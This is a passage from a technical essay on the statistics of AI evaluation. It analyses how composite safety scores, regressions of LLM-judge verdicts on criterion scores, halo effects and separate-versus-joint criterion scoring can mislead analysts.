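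A dashboard for the European Union's Code of Practice on general-purpose AI has a more deliberate overlap. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, rate 18 models on four risks named in the code, using 19 public benchmarks. Users of the dashboard can decide how much a model's capability should count against it. The formula is

score(w) = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w,

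where s is the model's safety score, c is its score on Artificial Analysis's capability index, and w is a setting from 0 to 1 that the user chooses with a slider. At 0 the score depends only on safety, and at 1 only on capability. A model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 50 gets 80 at the first setting, 63 halfway and 50 at the last.

Taking logarithms turns the formula into a weighted sum:

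ln score = (1 − w) ln s + w ln(100 − c).

If an analyst downloads the scores and regresses ln score on ln s and ln(100 − c), the coefficients will be exactly 1 − w and w, with an R-squared of 1. If the slider sets w to 0.3, the "effect" of capability is 0.3. Moving the slider to 0.6 doubles that effect without any new testing of the models.

Leaving out the safety score doesn't solve the problem. If b is the slope from regressing ln s on ln(100 − c), then regressing ln score on ln(100 − c) alone gives

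slope = w + (1 − w)b.

Only b depends on how the models behaved. Suppose b is −0.5, meaning that more capable models tend to do better on the safety tests. The user's setting then determines what the analyst finds.

| Setting w | Slope | Apparent finding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | More capable models are safer |
| 1/3 | 0 | Capability makes no difference |
| 2/3 | 0.5 | More capable models are less safe |

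The formula is a reasonable definition of risk, since a capable model can do more damage than a weak one that is equally willing to help. It makes the dashboard's score formative, with capability as an ingredient the user can add or leave out. Emmerson and colleagues included the slider to make this assumption visible, but only 10 of the 21 people who tried the dashboard said they understood what the score does not represent.

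### What a redundant total adds

Economists have argued for decades about correlated components in indices of development. McGillivray and Noorbakhsh (2004), in *Composite Indices of Human Well-being*, discuss this in a survey of about 40 years of such indices. The best-known case is the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. Cahill (2005), in *Is the Human Development Index Redundant?*, showed that a wide range of weights produce indices statistically identical to the official one, and that two of the three components nearly reproduce it. Cahill says this could mean either that the index is robust, because its results don't depend on debatable weights, or that it is largely redundant.

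Both readings rest on the fact that a country that beats another on every component also beats it on any weighted mean. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009), in *Rank robustness of composite indices*, found that some comparisons in the Human Development Index hold under any weights while others are fragile. With two components and no ties, the share of comparisons that always hold is (1 + τ)/2, where τ is Kendall's rank correlation, which is based on how many pairs the two components put in the same order. If τ is 0.6, for example, 80 percent of the comparisons hold under any weights.

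In Pal's data, the uplift and the jailbreak success rate put all twelve models in the same order, so τ is 1. An index of just those two subscores would rank the models the same way under any weights, but the second subscore would add nothing to the ranking.

Redundancy is useful in a reflective index because averaging several noisy measurements of one trait gives a more accurate measurement. If the subscores correlate at 0.5, the trait accounts for half of the variation in a single subscore but 86 percent of the variation in the sum of six. Averaging helps in this way only if the errors are independent. Pal's uplift contains the same errors as the jailbreak success rate, so adding it doesn't cancel them.

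However, more accuracy doesn't always require more benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could estimate a model's full score on several of the benchmarks from about ten well-chosen questions, which cut the cost of those tests by 97 to 99 percent. They could also rank models almost correctly by refusal strictness with 25 questions. An evaluator who needs only a ranking on one trait may therefore not need a large composite.

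In a formative index, a subscore that adds little to the current ranking may still be worth keeping. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two of the harmful-request benchmarks, correlate at 0.89 across the 134 models, so dropping either would probably change the ranking little. But if a developer trained a model specifically to refuse HarmBench's requests, the model's HarmBench score could rise while its SORRY-Bench score stayed the same. An evaluator who had dropped SORRY-Bench as redundant would not see this discrepancy.

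## The view that learned evaluators escape the problem

A *learned evaluator* is a trained model that gives scores. The most common kind is an LLM judge, a language model that reads other models' answers and grades them. On the fourth view, a regression of a judge's overall verdict on its criterion scores is a real finding, because no formula connects them. Whether that is right depends on what produces the total:

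- With a *summed rubric*, a judge marks each item on a list and code adds up the marks.
- With a *separate verdict*, the judge scores several criteria and also gives an overall verdict of its own.
- With *learned weights*, a model learns from examples how much each attribute of an answer should count.

### Code that adds up the marks

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten claims. The judge answered yes or no for each claim, and the total was the number of yeses. Zhu had written the answers and so knew which claims each one contained. On the 180 answers with usable output, the judge got 4.7 percent of its decisions wrong. Most of the errors were yeses for missing claims. The judge answered yes for 10.4 percent of the missing claims and no for only 0.1 percent of those present.

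None of this affects a regression of the judge's totals on its ten marks, which has an R-squared of 1 and a coefficient of 1 for each mark. A useful regression would compare the judge's totals with the correct ones, which don't depend on the judge. The two sets of totals have a correlation of 0.921, which gives an R-squared of 0.85.

Rubric scores are commonly summed into a total. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, GPT-5.4-mini scores each solution on ten dimensions, and the scores combine into a total out of 100. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), which tests the values that AI agents act on, applies one weighted formula to item scores from an LLM judge and from three psychologists. The judge and the psychologists agreed exactly on 91.8 percent of 1,080 items, which is evidence that the judge applies the rubric as people do. A regression of the totals on the item scores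 would not be evidence of this, because the formula would make it fit equally well whether or not the judge and the psychologists agreed.

### Verdicts that the judge gives directly

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, ran the regression on separate verdicts. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. For each prompt, a judge compares a model's answer with the answer of a fixed baseline model. The instructions asked the judge to do three things in a single reply:

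1. compare the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style;
2. think about how much each criterion should count for this task and field;
3. give an overall verdict.

The criteria and the verdict have the same five labels, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which Feuer and colleagues converted to scores from 1 to 5. They told the judges to use no other criteria and to call a tie when in doubt.

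*Schematic adherence* is the R-squared from regressing a judge's overall verdicts on its own criterion scores. With o for the verdict on one comparison and f₁ to f₅ for the criterion scores, the linear version is

o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + … + β₅f₅ + error.

A polynomial version adds the square of each score and the product of each pair, for a total of 20 predictors. It can detect, for example, a judge that penalises an unsafe answer more heavily when the answer is also wrong. Feuer and colleagues use the higher of the two R-squared values, which is the polynomial one because the polynomial includes the linear formula as a special case.

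| Judge | Linear R-squared | Polynomial R-squared | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.703 | 0.738 | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.518 | 0.554 | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.459 | 0.481 | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.369–0.376 | 0.394–0.400 | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.260 | 0.292 | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.068–0.101 | 0.095–0.126 | 87.4–90.5% |

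None of these figures follows from a formula, so the fourth view is correct on this point. An analyst should distrust a high R-squared when the total is computed from its subscores, because such a total always fits them. With a judge, the warning sign is instead a low R-squared, which suggests that the judge reached the verdict in some way that the criterion scores don't capture. Adding squares and products of the criterion scores raises R-squared by less than 0.04 for every judge, so simple curves and interactions explain little of what the linear regression misses.

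Even a high R-squared would not establish which criterion matters most. On the same benchmark, Feuer and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria, averaged over the four judges. If every pair of the five criteria correlates at 0.93, any four predict 91 percent of the variation in the fifth. The standard error of each coefficient is then about 3.4 times what it would be if the criteria were uncorrelated. A few odd comparisons could therefore change whether safety or style appears most important. One possible reason for the high correlations is *halo*, where a general impression of an answer affects all of its scores.

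Scoring everything in one reply might have caused these problems. To check, Feuer and colleagues had judges assess correctness, conciseness and style one at a time. The scores changed dramatically, but the models stayed in much the same order, so they concluded that their findings did not come from joint scoring. The test is too weak to support that conclusion, because it omits completeness and safety, and it compares rankings of models, not the fit between verdicts and criterion scores. Under the stricter standard in *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), an ideal judge gives a criterion the same score whichever other criteria accompany it, and these judges did not.

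Feuer and colleagues also propose an index of *psychometric validity*. It averages three statistics, one for how consistently each criterion behaves across questions and two for how well the criteria can be told apart. They conclude from it that a lot of uncertainty remains in the benchmark.

Zhu warns that a judge with a higher Cronbach's alpha, the index's consistency statistic, is not necessarily more accurate, because errors that cluster together can raise alpha. In Zhu's data, a version of alpha for yes-or-no marks was 0.522 for the judge and 0.523 for error-free marks. The statistic mostly reflected how Zhu had built the set of answers.

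### Why the final ranking fits almost perfectly

Feuer and colleagues ran the same regression on Arena-Hard Auto's final rankings. The linear R-squared rose to 0.998 and the polynomial R-squared to 1.000. In their chart, they attribute the result to GPT-4o-mini, the judge whose single verdicts had a linear R-squared of 0.703. They blame the conversion of verdicts into Elo ratings, a chess system that gives each player a single strength score. But averaging over prompts is enough to produce a figure this high.

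Suppose a fraction g of the explained variation in single verdicts comes from differences between models, and the rest from differences between prompts. Suppose also that the unexplained part of each verdict is unrelated to the unexplained part of any other. Averaging over n prompts leaves the differences between models intact and divides the other variances by n. If R² is the R-squared for single verdicts, then

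R-squared for averages = (ng + 1 − g)R² / [(ng + 1 − g)R² + 1 − R²].

The table shows the result when g is one half, for GPT-4o-mini and for the lowest linear figure in the study.

| Prompts averaged | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| 500 | 0.998 | 0.95 |

With all 500 prompts, GPT-4o-mini reaches the 0.998 that Feuer and colleagues found. Even a judge whose single verdicts are almost unrelated to its criterion scores would reach 0.95. These calculations assume that g is one half, but GPT-4o-mini's figure would still be 0.996 if g were one fifth. Large differences between the models are plausible because they range from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4.

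The Elo conversion adds little beyond this averaging. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that model A beats model B is

1 / (1 + e^(b − a)),

where a and b are their ratings. In Arena-Hard's scoring, a tie is worth half a win, a slight preference one win and a strong preference three. Since each model faces only the baseline, the best-fitting rating is the one that exactly reproduces its weighted share of wins. Converting the ratings back into win rates therefore returns a weighted average of the verdicts.

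Feuer and colleagues object that Elo enforces transitivity, the assumption that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. The ranking does assume that a model with a better record against the baseline would also win a direct match. But the benchmark includes no direct matches between the ranked models, so the conversion to Elo doesn't hide any results that contradict this assumption.

The small number of models explains the polynomial's perfect fit. None of the study's three sets has more than 12 models, and the polynomial has 21 coefficients, counting the intercept. If the regression used only one set, the polynomial would fit any ranking exactly, even a random one. The linear version has six coefficients. With 12 models and five random predictors, its expected R-squared is about 0.45, and the chance of reaching 0.998 is below one in ten million if the scores follow a bell curve. The small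 number of models therefore inflates the linear version's R-squared but can't explain a value that high.

The R-squared of 0.998 is some evidence that GPT-4o-mini did not consistently give certain models higher scores for reasons missing from its criterion scores. Such favouritism would not have averaged out, and if it made up a tenth of the unexplained variance, the predicted R-squared would be about 0.92. But a reader who saw only the 0.998 might conclude that individual verdicts almost always follow the rubric, when a linear formula based on the criterion scores leaves about 30 percent of the variation in those verdicts unexplained. That mistake would be serious for anyone who uses single verdicts as training data or to flag answers for a safety review.

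An average score can hide many changes in a judge's individual verdicts. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1, a newer judge, compare the same two models' answers to 500 Arena-Hard prompts several times. Between identical runs, the verdict changed between a win, a tie and a loss on 21.2 percent of prompts, but the total moved by only about one point out of 100 because the changes mostly cancelled out. Of the 105 prompts whose verdicts changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other.

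Yorke also told the judge to put accuracy first. The outcome then differed from the default on 26.9 percent of prompts, which is 6.7 percentage points more than rerunning would explain. The total changed by only half a point. A total can therefore stay almost the same when the judge's criteria change, so it is a poor guide to those criteria.

### Whether the unexplained part is incoherence

Feuer and colleagues instructed their judges to weight the criteria differently for different tasks, but their regression gives each criterion one weight for all 500 prompts. Even a judge that follows the rubric should therefore leave some variance unexplained, yet they treat the unexplained variance as evidence that judges fail to follow their rubric.

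Suppose a judge scores responses on correctness and style, which are unrelated and have equal variances. Each verdict is an exact weighted sum of the two scores, with weights of 0.8 for correctness and 0.2 for style on coding prompts, and the reverse on creative writing. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, the regression gives each criterion a weight of 0.5. The explained variance is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and the total variance is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so R-squared is 0.74, the same as GPT-4o-mini's. Adding squares and products of the scores doesn't raise R-squared, because the weights depend on the prompt.

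This defence depends on how strongly the criteria correlate. If they always rise and fall together, the judge's weighting makes no difference. The table shows the unexplained variance for the judge in the example and for an extreme judge that bases each verdict on one of five criteria, using each criterion for a fifth of the prompts.

| Correlation between criteria | Weights of 0.8 and 0.2, then reversed | One of five criteria per prompt |
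|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 40% |
| 0.93 | 1% | 6% |

The study's two main findings therefore affect each other. If criteria correlate at 0.93 within single comparisons, changing weights can explain almost none of the missing variance, and even GPT-4o-mini has a problem. If 0.93 is instead the correlation between models' average scores, averaging has inflated it, and GPT-4o-mini may have followed its instructions. Feuer and colleagues define a version of the regression with separate weights for each cluster of questions, which would help show which reading is right, but they report no results from it.

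Changing weights alone can't explain DeepSeek-R1-32B's results. Without reasoning, 87 to 90 percent of the variance in its verdicts is unexplained, more than for the extreme judge even with unrelated criteria. Rounding may contribute, since the verdict has only five labels. Rounding a weighted sum to the nearest label adds an error variance of about 1/12, which is about 8 percent of the verdicts' variance if their standard deviation is one label.

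The other cause is missing answers. When the software could not extract a score, it recorded "no preference". This happened for 13 to 17 percent of DeepSeek-R1-32B's criterion scores in the two settings without reasoning, and for 33 percent of GPT-3.5-Turbo's safety scores. Neither cause is large enough to explain most of DeepSeek-R1-32B's result.

### Newer judges

All four judges are old, dating from early 2025 or earlier. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides related evidence on 21 judges, including recent ones such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For each of 50,013 pairs of answers, a judge gave an overall verdict and, in separate calls, picked the answer with more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, factual accuracy and harmfulness. It made every attribute comparison twice, once with the answers in each order, and Cao and colleagues kept only the consistent results.

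They then used a logistic regression to predict each judge's verdicts from a weighted sum of its own attribute comparisons. With ties excluded, the predictions on held-out data were right 82.2 percent of the time on average across 19 judges. Accuracy ranged from 71.8 percent for a small DeepSeek model to 87.0 percent for Gemma-4-31B. It was 82.4 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B, apparently the same judge that had done worst in the earlier study.

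Accuracy can be roughly converted to R-squared. If verdicts and predictions are both evenly split between the two answers, 82.4 percent accuracy implies a correlation of 2 × 0.824 − 1 = 0.648, and a squared correlation of 0.42. That is well above the 0.10 to 0.29 that Feuer and colleagues found for DeepSeek-R1-32B, but it leaves more than half of the variance unexplained.

The two studies differ in too many ways for the second to count as a replication. One likely reason for the better fit is that 87 attributes cover more of what the judge responds to than five criteria do. If so, DeepSeek-R1-32B's verdicts in the earlier study weren't random, but were partly based on criteria that the instructions ruled out. Separate calls also stop a judge from adjusting its attribute scores to match a verdict in the same reply.

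Each judge's weights are also stable. When Cao and colleagues fitted them separately on two halves of the data, the estimated reliability was between 0.91 and 0.99. Different judges' weights correlated at only 0.61 on average. So judges seem to have consistent priorities of their own, even if a weighted sum captures them imperfectly. Cao and colleagues note that judges may also change their weights from one query to the next.

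One of their experiments suggests that a closer fit isn't always better. They gave four judges a rubric of six attributes chosen to match the human or benchmark labels in each dataset. All four then agreed with those labels more often, but their original attribute comparisons predicted their verdicts less well. For Qwen3.5-27B, agreement with the labels rose from 70.8 to 73.3 percent, while the accuracy of the predictions fell from 84.6 to 82.0 percent. The judges had made the attribute comparisons before they saw the rubric, which may explain part of the fall. Even so, an evaluator who chose the judge with the highest R-squared could reject a more accurate one.

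As with computed indices, an attribute's weight can differ from its influence. Harmfulness has the largest weight of the 87 attributes, more than five times a judge's typical weight. But judges gave a consistent answer about which response was more harmful for only about 13 percent of pairs, so harmfulness can't affect most verdicts. The two responses rarely differ in harmfulness here, and a set of dangerous requests could give a very different result.

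### The residual as a measure of bias

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, turn the unexplained variance into a measure of bias:

bias measure = √(1 − schematic adherence).

GPT-4o-mini's adherence of 0.738 gives a bias measure of 0.51, and DeepSeek-R1-32B's lowest figure gives 0.95. The method then moves every score towards a central value and adds random noise. This is meant to guarantee that, with high probability, a bias of the measured size changes the scores by no more than a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1 percent chance of failure, the adjusted rankings correlated with the originals at 0.61 to 0.99 across the same four judges and two kinds of bias.

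The guarantee depends on how bias is measured. For other biases, such as sensitivity to formatting, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar change something irrelevant and see how far the scores move. For adherence, they change nothing. They take the typical size of the regression's errors, as a share of the verdicts' standard deviation, and so treat anything the regression misses as bias. The obedient judge with changing weights would have a bias measure of 0.51, the same as GPT-4o-mini. A judge with a summed rubric would have a measure of zero even if every mark were wrong, because the regression would always fit its totals exactly.

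The high correlations with the original rankings are also less impressive than they look. By the method's formula, guaranteeing a tolerance of 0.5 against a bias measure of 0.51 requires shrinking the scores to less than 7 percent of their original spread. Shrinking all scores by the same proportion doesn't change their order, so only the noise can disturb the ranking. The adjusted scores show more uncertainty about the differences between models, which helps if the uncertainty is justified. But the adjustment can't make a verdict more accurate, and the three researchers don't claim that it does.

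### Weights that a model learns

Cao and colleagues also built evaluators with learned weights. For each of 17 datasets, they kept each judge's attribute comparisons fixed and used the dataset's labels to learn how much each attribute should count. On held-out pairs, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5 to 72.0 percent, and all 21 judges improved.

No person chose those weights, but within one dataset the evaluator's score is still a weighted sum before it is converted to a probability. Regressing that score on the 87 comparisons is therefore circular and can at best recover the learned weights. The evaluator's agreement with labels on new pairs is a better test of whether those weights are good.

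Combining datasets breaks the perfect fit. Choosing the more verbose answer matches the label 79 percent of the time in Nectar but only 27 percent of the time in PPE Best-of-K. A single regression across both would give verbosity one weight, which could be near zero even though verbosity matters a lot in each dataset.

Some *reward models*, which give the scores that developers use to train language models, vary their weights in a similar way. Cao and colleagues cite ArmoRM, a 2024 reward model that combines several scores using weights that depend on the context. If p is the prompt, x₁ to xₖ are the attribute scores and g₁(p) to gₖ(p) are the weights for that prompt, such a model calculates

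score = g₁(p)x₁ + g₂(p)x₂ + … + gₖ(p)xₖ.

A regression with fixed weights can only approximate this rule. If the weights are unrelated to the attribute scores, each coefficient estimates the average weight of its attribute over the prompts in the sample. For a model that switches between weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the coefficients are both 0.5, a weight the model never uses. Different prompts would give a different average. The model computes every total exactly from the attribute scores, but with two unrelated attributes R-squared is again 0.74, which an analyst might take as proof that the total is not computed from them.

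An analyst with access to the model can read the weights for each prompt without running a regression. The weights show what the model rewards, which depends on the labels it was trained on. If the people who supplied the labels preferred confident answers, the model may give confidence a large weight whether or not confident answers are safer.

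## Whether a judge's subscores and verdict are independent

A judge model produces its criterion scores and its overall verdict from the same text. No formula connects them, but anything that affects how the model reads the text can affect every score at once. One such influence is the halo effect, in which a general impression changes the ratings of specific qualities. Psychologists have studied it in human raters since Edward Thorndike's work in 1920. For example, a teacher who admires an essay's argument may mark its spelling too generously. If a judge has a strong halo effect, its verdicts can closely follow its criterion scores even though no criterion influences the verdict.

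### A close fit without any influence

Suppose a judge forms a general impression, H, of each answer, and that H has a variance of 1 across answers. The judge gives five criterion scores. Each is the impression plus its own random noise, with a variance of 0.5:

xᵢ = H + eᵢ.

The verdict is the same impression plus noise with a variance of 0.1:

V = H + u.

The five scores are interchangeable, so the best prediction of the verdict uses their mean. Averaging cuts the noise variance from 0.5 to 0.1, which gives the mean a variance of 1.1. The verdict's variance is also 1.1, and the covariance between the two is the variance of H, which is 1. Therefore

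R-squared = 1² / (1.1 × 1.1) = 0.83.

That is higher than the schematic adherence of any judge Feuer and colleagues tested. The regression also gives each criterion a coefficient of 0.18, which an analyst might read as the effect of one more point for safety or accuracy. The real effect is zero, because the judge does not use the criterion scores.

Exposing the mistake would take an experiment that changes something, not more analysis of the same scores. Suppose another judge has the same criterion scores but does base its verdict on them, by taking their mean and adding noise with a variance of 0.231. The correlations would be the same, at 0.67 between any two criteria and 0.78 between each criterion and the verdict, and R-squared would still be 0.83. But for this judge, raising a criterion by one point raises the verdict by 0.2.

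The impression in this model is not necessarily an error. Accurate answers are often also clear and complete, so even a perfect judge's criterion scores would correlate. To detect a halo effect, a researcher has to separate the correlation the judge adds from the correlation already in the answers.

### Why raw correlations are not enough

Zhao, Jiao and Xu (2026), in *Beyond Score Accuracy*, studied three LLM graders on 3,041 students' answers to computer science questions. The graders' scores for coverage, reasoning and terminology correlated at 0.82 to 0.99. For one grader, Qwen-flash, the reasoning and terminology scores predicted 98 percent of the variation in coverage scores. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the three scores largely measure the same thing.

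The graders may have blurred three separate qualities, or students who covered the material may also have reasoned well. We can't tell which from the data because the instructors gave each answer only one grade. Either way, the correlations make regression coefficients hard to interpret. When Zhao and colleagues regressed the instructors' grades on DeepSeek's three scores, terminology had a coefficient of −0.12, although on its own it correlated with those grades at 0.65.

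Zhu knew the correct mark for every claim, and so could compare the correlations among the judge's marks with those among the correct marks. The average correlation between different claims was 0.098 for both, to three decimal places, so the judge's marks were as correlated as the answers alone would make them. This match did not rule out halo, because random errors would have made the marks less consistent, and the clustering of the judge's errors had offset that loss.

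### An audit of essay markers

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to measure halo without knowing the correct marks. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, then audited 12 language models from four providers, mainly on 977 Brazilian practice essays for a national school-leaving exam. Each model marked every essay three times, scoring all five of the exam's official competencies in a single reply each time.

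The audit used a many-facet Rasch model, which predicts each score from the essay, the judge and the competency. If Pₖ is the probability of the k-th score level,

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − α − δ − ρ − τₖ,

where θ is the essay's overall quality, α is the judge's severity, δ is the competency's difficulty, ρ allows for differences between the repeated markings, and τₖ is the difficulty of reaching level k. If a judge gives an essay more than the model predicts on one competency and also on the other four, the residuals (actual minus predicted scores) correlate. The audit's measure of halo is the average correlation between the residuals for different competencies.

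The mean across the 12 judges was 0.264, with a range from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. The raw correlations between competencies were much higher, at 0.48 to 0.79, but trained human raters had similar ones on a set of English essays, at 0.54 to 0.74. Sunkavalli does not count raw correlations as evidence of halo because good writers tend to be good at several things.

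In the worked model, the impression H can be split into a part that all judges share and a part peculiar to this judge, with variance b. If θ captures the shared part, the residuals correlate at b / (b + 0.5), so the observed correlation of 0.264 implies that b is 0.18. The remaining 82 percent of the impression's variance could be the essay's real quality or a mistake common to all the judges, such as overrating long essays. The residual measure misses such shared mistakes. It can also exaggerate halo, because a judge that correctly sees more merit in an essay than the others do will have positive residuals on every competency.

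Comparing the judges with people was difficult. The table shows the planned comparison, in which judges and people marked different essays, and a check that Sunkavalli added later, in which both marked the same English essays.

| Comparison | LLM judges | Trained human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Different essays | 0.15 to 0.49, mean 0.264 | 0.00 to 0.07 on one set, 0.26 on another |
| Same essays, first set | 0.07 to 0.36, median 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
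| Same essays, second set | 0.27 to 0.58, median 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

In the planned comparison, the judges' mean halo exceeded the pooled human figure of 0.148 by 0.116, just over the required margin of 0.10. In a later check on the same essays, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human. Sunkavalli gives the later check precedence but considers the question open.

The humans' halo figures rose sharply between the two analyses, although their scores were the same. This is probably because the later analysis estimated essay quality from 11 judges and only two humans. If a human disagreed with the judges about an essay as a whole, that human's residuals would have had the same sign on every trait, which the measure counts as halo. A halo figure therefore depends heavily on whose scores define the essay's quality.

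The exam's total is the sum of the five competency scores, so this part of the audit concerns whether the criteria are independent of each other, not of a separate verdict. In a separate call, 11 of the judges also gave 125 essays a single overall mark. The judges' severity changed by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores compared with the summed scores, so a model's direct verdict can differ considerably from the sum of its subscores. A difference that was the same for every essay would not affect R-squared, because the intercept would absorb it.

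### Fewer directions than criteria

If halo dominates a judge's scores, they should rise and fall together and contain less separate information than the number of criteria suggests. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* with *effective rank*, the number of independent weighted combinations of criteria, as in principal component analysis, needed to account for 95 percent of the variation in a judge's scores. On health advice in three Indian languages, human scores for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness had an effective rank of four. Of the 14 judges that had no extra training for the task, 11 had an effective rank of three or lower.

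These judges distinguished less among the four criteria than people did. But a high effective rank would not have shown that they assessed each criterion independently. The judge in the worked model derives all five scores from one impression, yet its effective rank is five. The direction corresponding to that impression accounts for 73 percent of the variation, and the other four account for about 7 percent each, so four directions together reach only 93 percent. Effective rank counts random noise as separate information, and some of the extra directions in the human scores may also be noise. Mukherjee and colleagues stress that their measures describe the scores, not the computation inside a model. They also found that effective rank hardly predicted how well a judge agreed with people.

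### Scoring criteria together or apart

Scoring each criterion in a separate call stops an earlier score from directly affecting a later one. But the same model still evaluates the same answer each time, so the same overall assessment may influence every score.

Scoring each criterion in a separate call changes the scores. When Sunkavalli tried this with six cheaper judges on 125 essays, the halo shrank for five of them, and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* compared separate and joint scoring on medical answers with up to ten criteria each. For Qwen3-32B, 88.7 percent of the individual marks were the same either way, but only 36 percent of the answers got the same marks on every criterion. Repeated runs of the same method agreed at least 98 percent of the time, so chance variation can't explain the difference.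 *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that a criterion's position in the list also significantly affected its score in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion.

Some dependence remains even when a judge sees only one criterion at a time. *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (Li and Chaturvedi, 2026) looked for it in texts that humans scored unevenly across criteria, such as a fluent summary that leaves out the main news. A judge influenced by fluency should rate the relevance of that summary less accurately than the relevance of one that is equally good or bad on every criterion. The paper's measure, CorrGap, is the difference between the judge's correlation with human scores on even texts and on uneven ones. The table gives averages over four writing tasks for three judges.

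| Method | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One criterion per call | 0.183 | 0.161 | 0.164 |
| One per call, told to ignore the others | 0.186 | 0.163 | 0.161 |
| All criteria in one call | 0.189 | 0.152 | 0.205 |
| One per call, irrelevant reasoning removed | 0.164 | 0.142 | 0.139 |

Scoring each criterion in a separate call clearly helped only Qwen3, and telling the judge to ignore the other criteria had almost no effect. The most reliable remedy was to delete remarks about other criteria from the judge's written reasoning and ask for a new score.

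CorrGap can't be negative, so a small value may be due to chance. Li and Chaturvedi therefore also tested a method that checks a summary's facts one by one, which gives style little chance to sway the score. Its gap on news summaries was only 0.05 to 0.06, compared with 0.12 to 0.22 for general judges scoring the same criterion. Uneven human scores are also more likely to contain a human error, which would lower even an independent judge's correlation with them. That probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the human annotators agreed with each other about equally well on even and uneven texts.

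Greater independence does not guarantee greater accuracy. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) had twelve judges compare 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. Scoring the criteria separately barely changed the judges' average agreement with people. When the judges also had to give reasons, separate scoring lowered agreement for all twelve. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tested judges that handle images as well as text, found that the effect of scoring all the criteria together varied by model.

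One reason for the weak effect on accuracy may be that halo rarely makes a judge wrong in ordinary comparisons. In Mikhailov and colleagues' data, human annotators preferred different responses on different criteria in only 10.2 percent of pairs, and they called 94.6 percent of the safety comparisons a tie. With so many ties, data like these can hardly show whether a judge's safety score is independent of its overall verdict.

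### Marks that the rubric predicts

A judge's marks can also depend on something other than the response. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained classifiers to predict whether a judge would pass a response on a criterion, using only the text of the criterion. After corrections for unequal numbers of passes and fails, the classifiers scored above 0.5 on standard measures of accuracy, and above 0.8 in some cases.

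This is weaker evidence against the judge than it seems, because even a perfect judge's marks would be partly predictable from the rubric. A criterion that requires the exact starting dose of a drug is harder to meet than one that requires a polite tone. Bagaria and colleagues recognised this and ran two experiments that ruled out difficulty as the explanation. In one, they kept the criterion and replaced a response that met it with one that violated it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, reversed its mark as expected in only 37.7 percent of 493 pairs. In the other, they kept the response and reversed the meaning of the criterion, and the mark changed in 16.8 percent of cases for one model's responses and 32.2 percent for another's. The judge was small, and a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the altered texts, so some of the alterations may have failed.

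This can inflate a regression only if the criteria differ between responses, because wording that stays constant can't make the scores correlate. Medical benchmarks such as the one Bagaria and colleagues used have different criteria for each conversation. If an analyst pools the conversations, leniently worded criteria might raise both subscores and verdicts, and the analyst might mistake the resulting correlation for an effect of the responses.

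### Using a different judge for the verdict

An evaluator can get the criterion scores from one model and the verdict from another. In the worked model, if 0.18 of the impression's variance is specific to each judge, as the essay audit's average would imply, R-squared falls from 0.83 to 0.56. It falls because the two judges share only the rest of the impression. The drop estimates how much of the original fit came from the part of the impression specific to a single judge.

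The remaining 0.56 could still include errors that both judges make. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared LLM judges with Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no reasoning. Where Jev was most confident and disagreed with the human label, 96.0 percent of the LLM judges' marks matched Jev's answer. If the errors were independent, about 50 percent would have matched. Some of the shared "errors" may reflect unwritten conventions among the human raters, but the models clearly had more in common than their designs suggest.

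Mukherjee and colleagues found a similar pattern when five judges and three people assessed whether answers in Indian languages were linguistically acceptable. Judges correlated with each other at 0.356 and people with each other at 0.357, but judges correlated with people at only 0.207. The judges seem to have shared a standard that differed from people's. A second model would therefore be a poor check on that standard, and a human would be a better one.

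### Changing one criterion at a time

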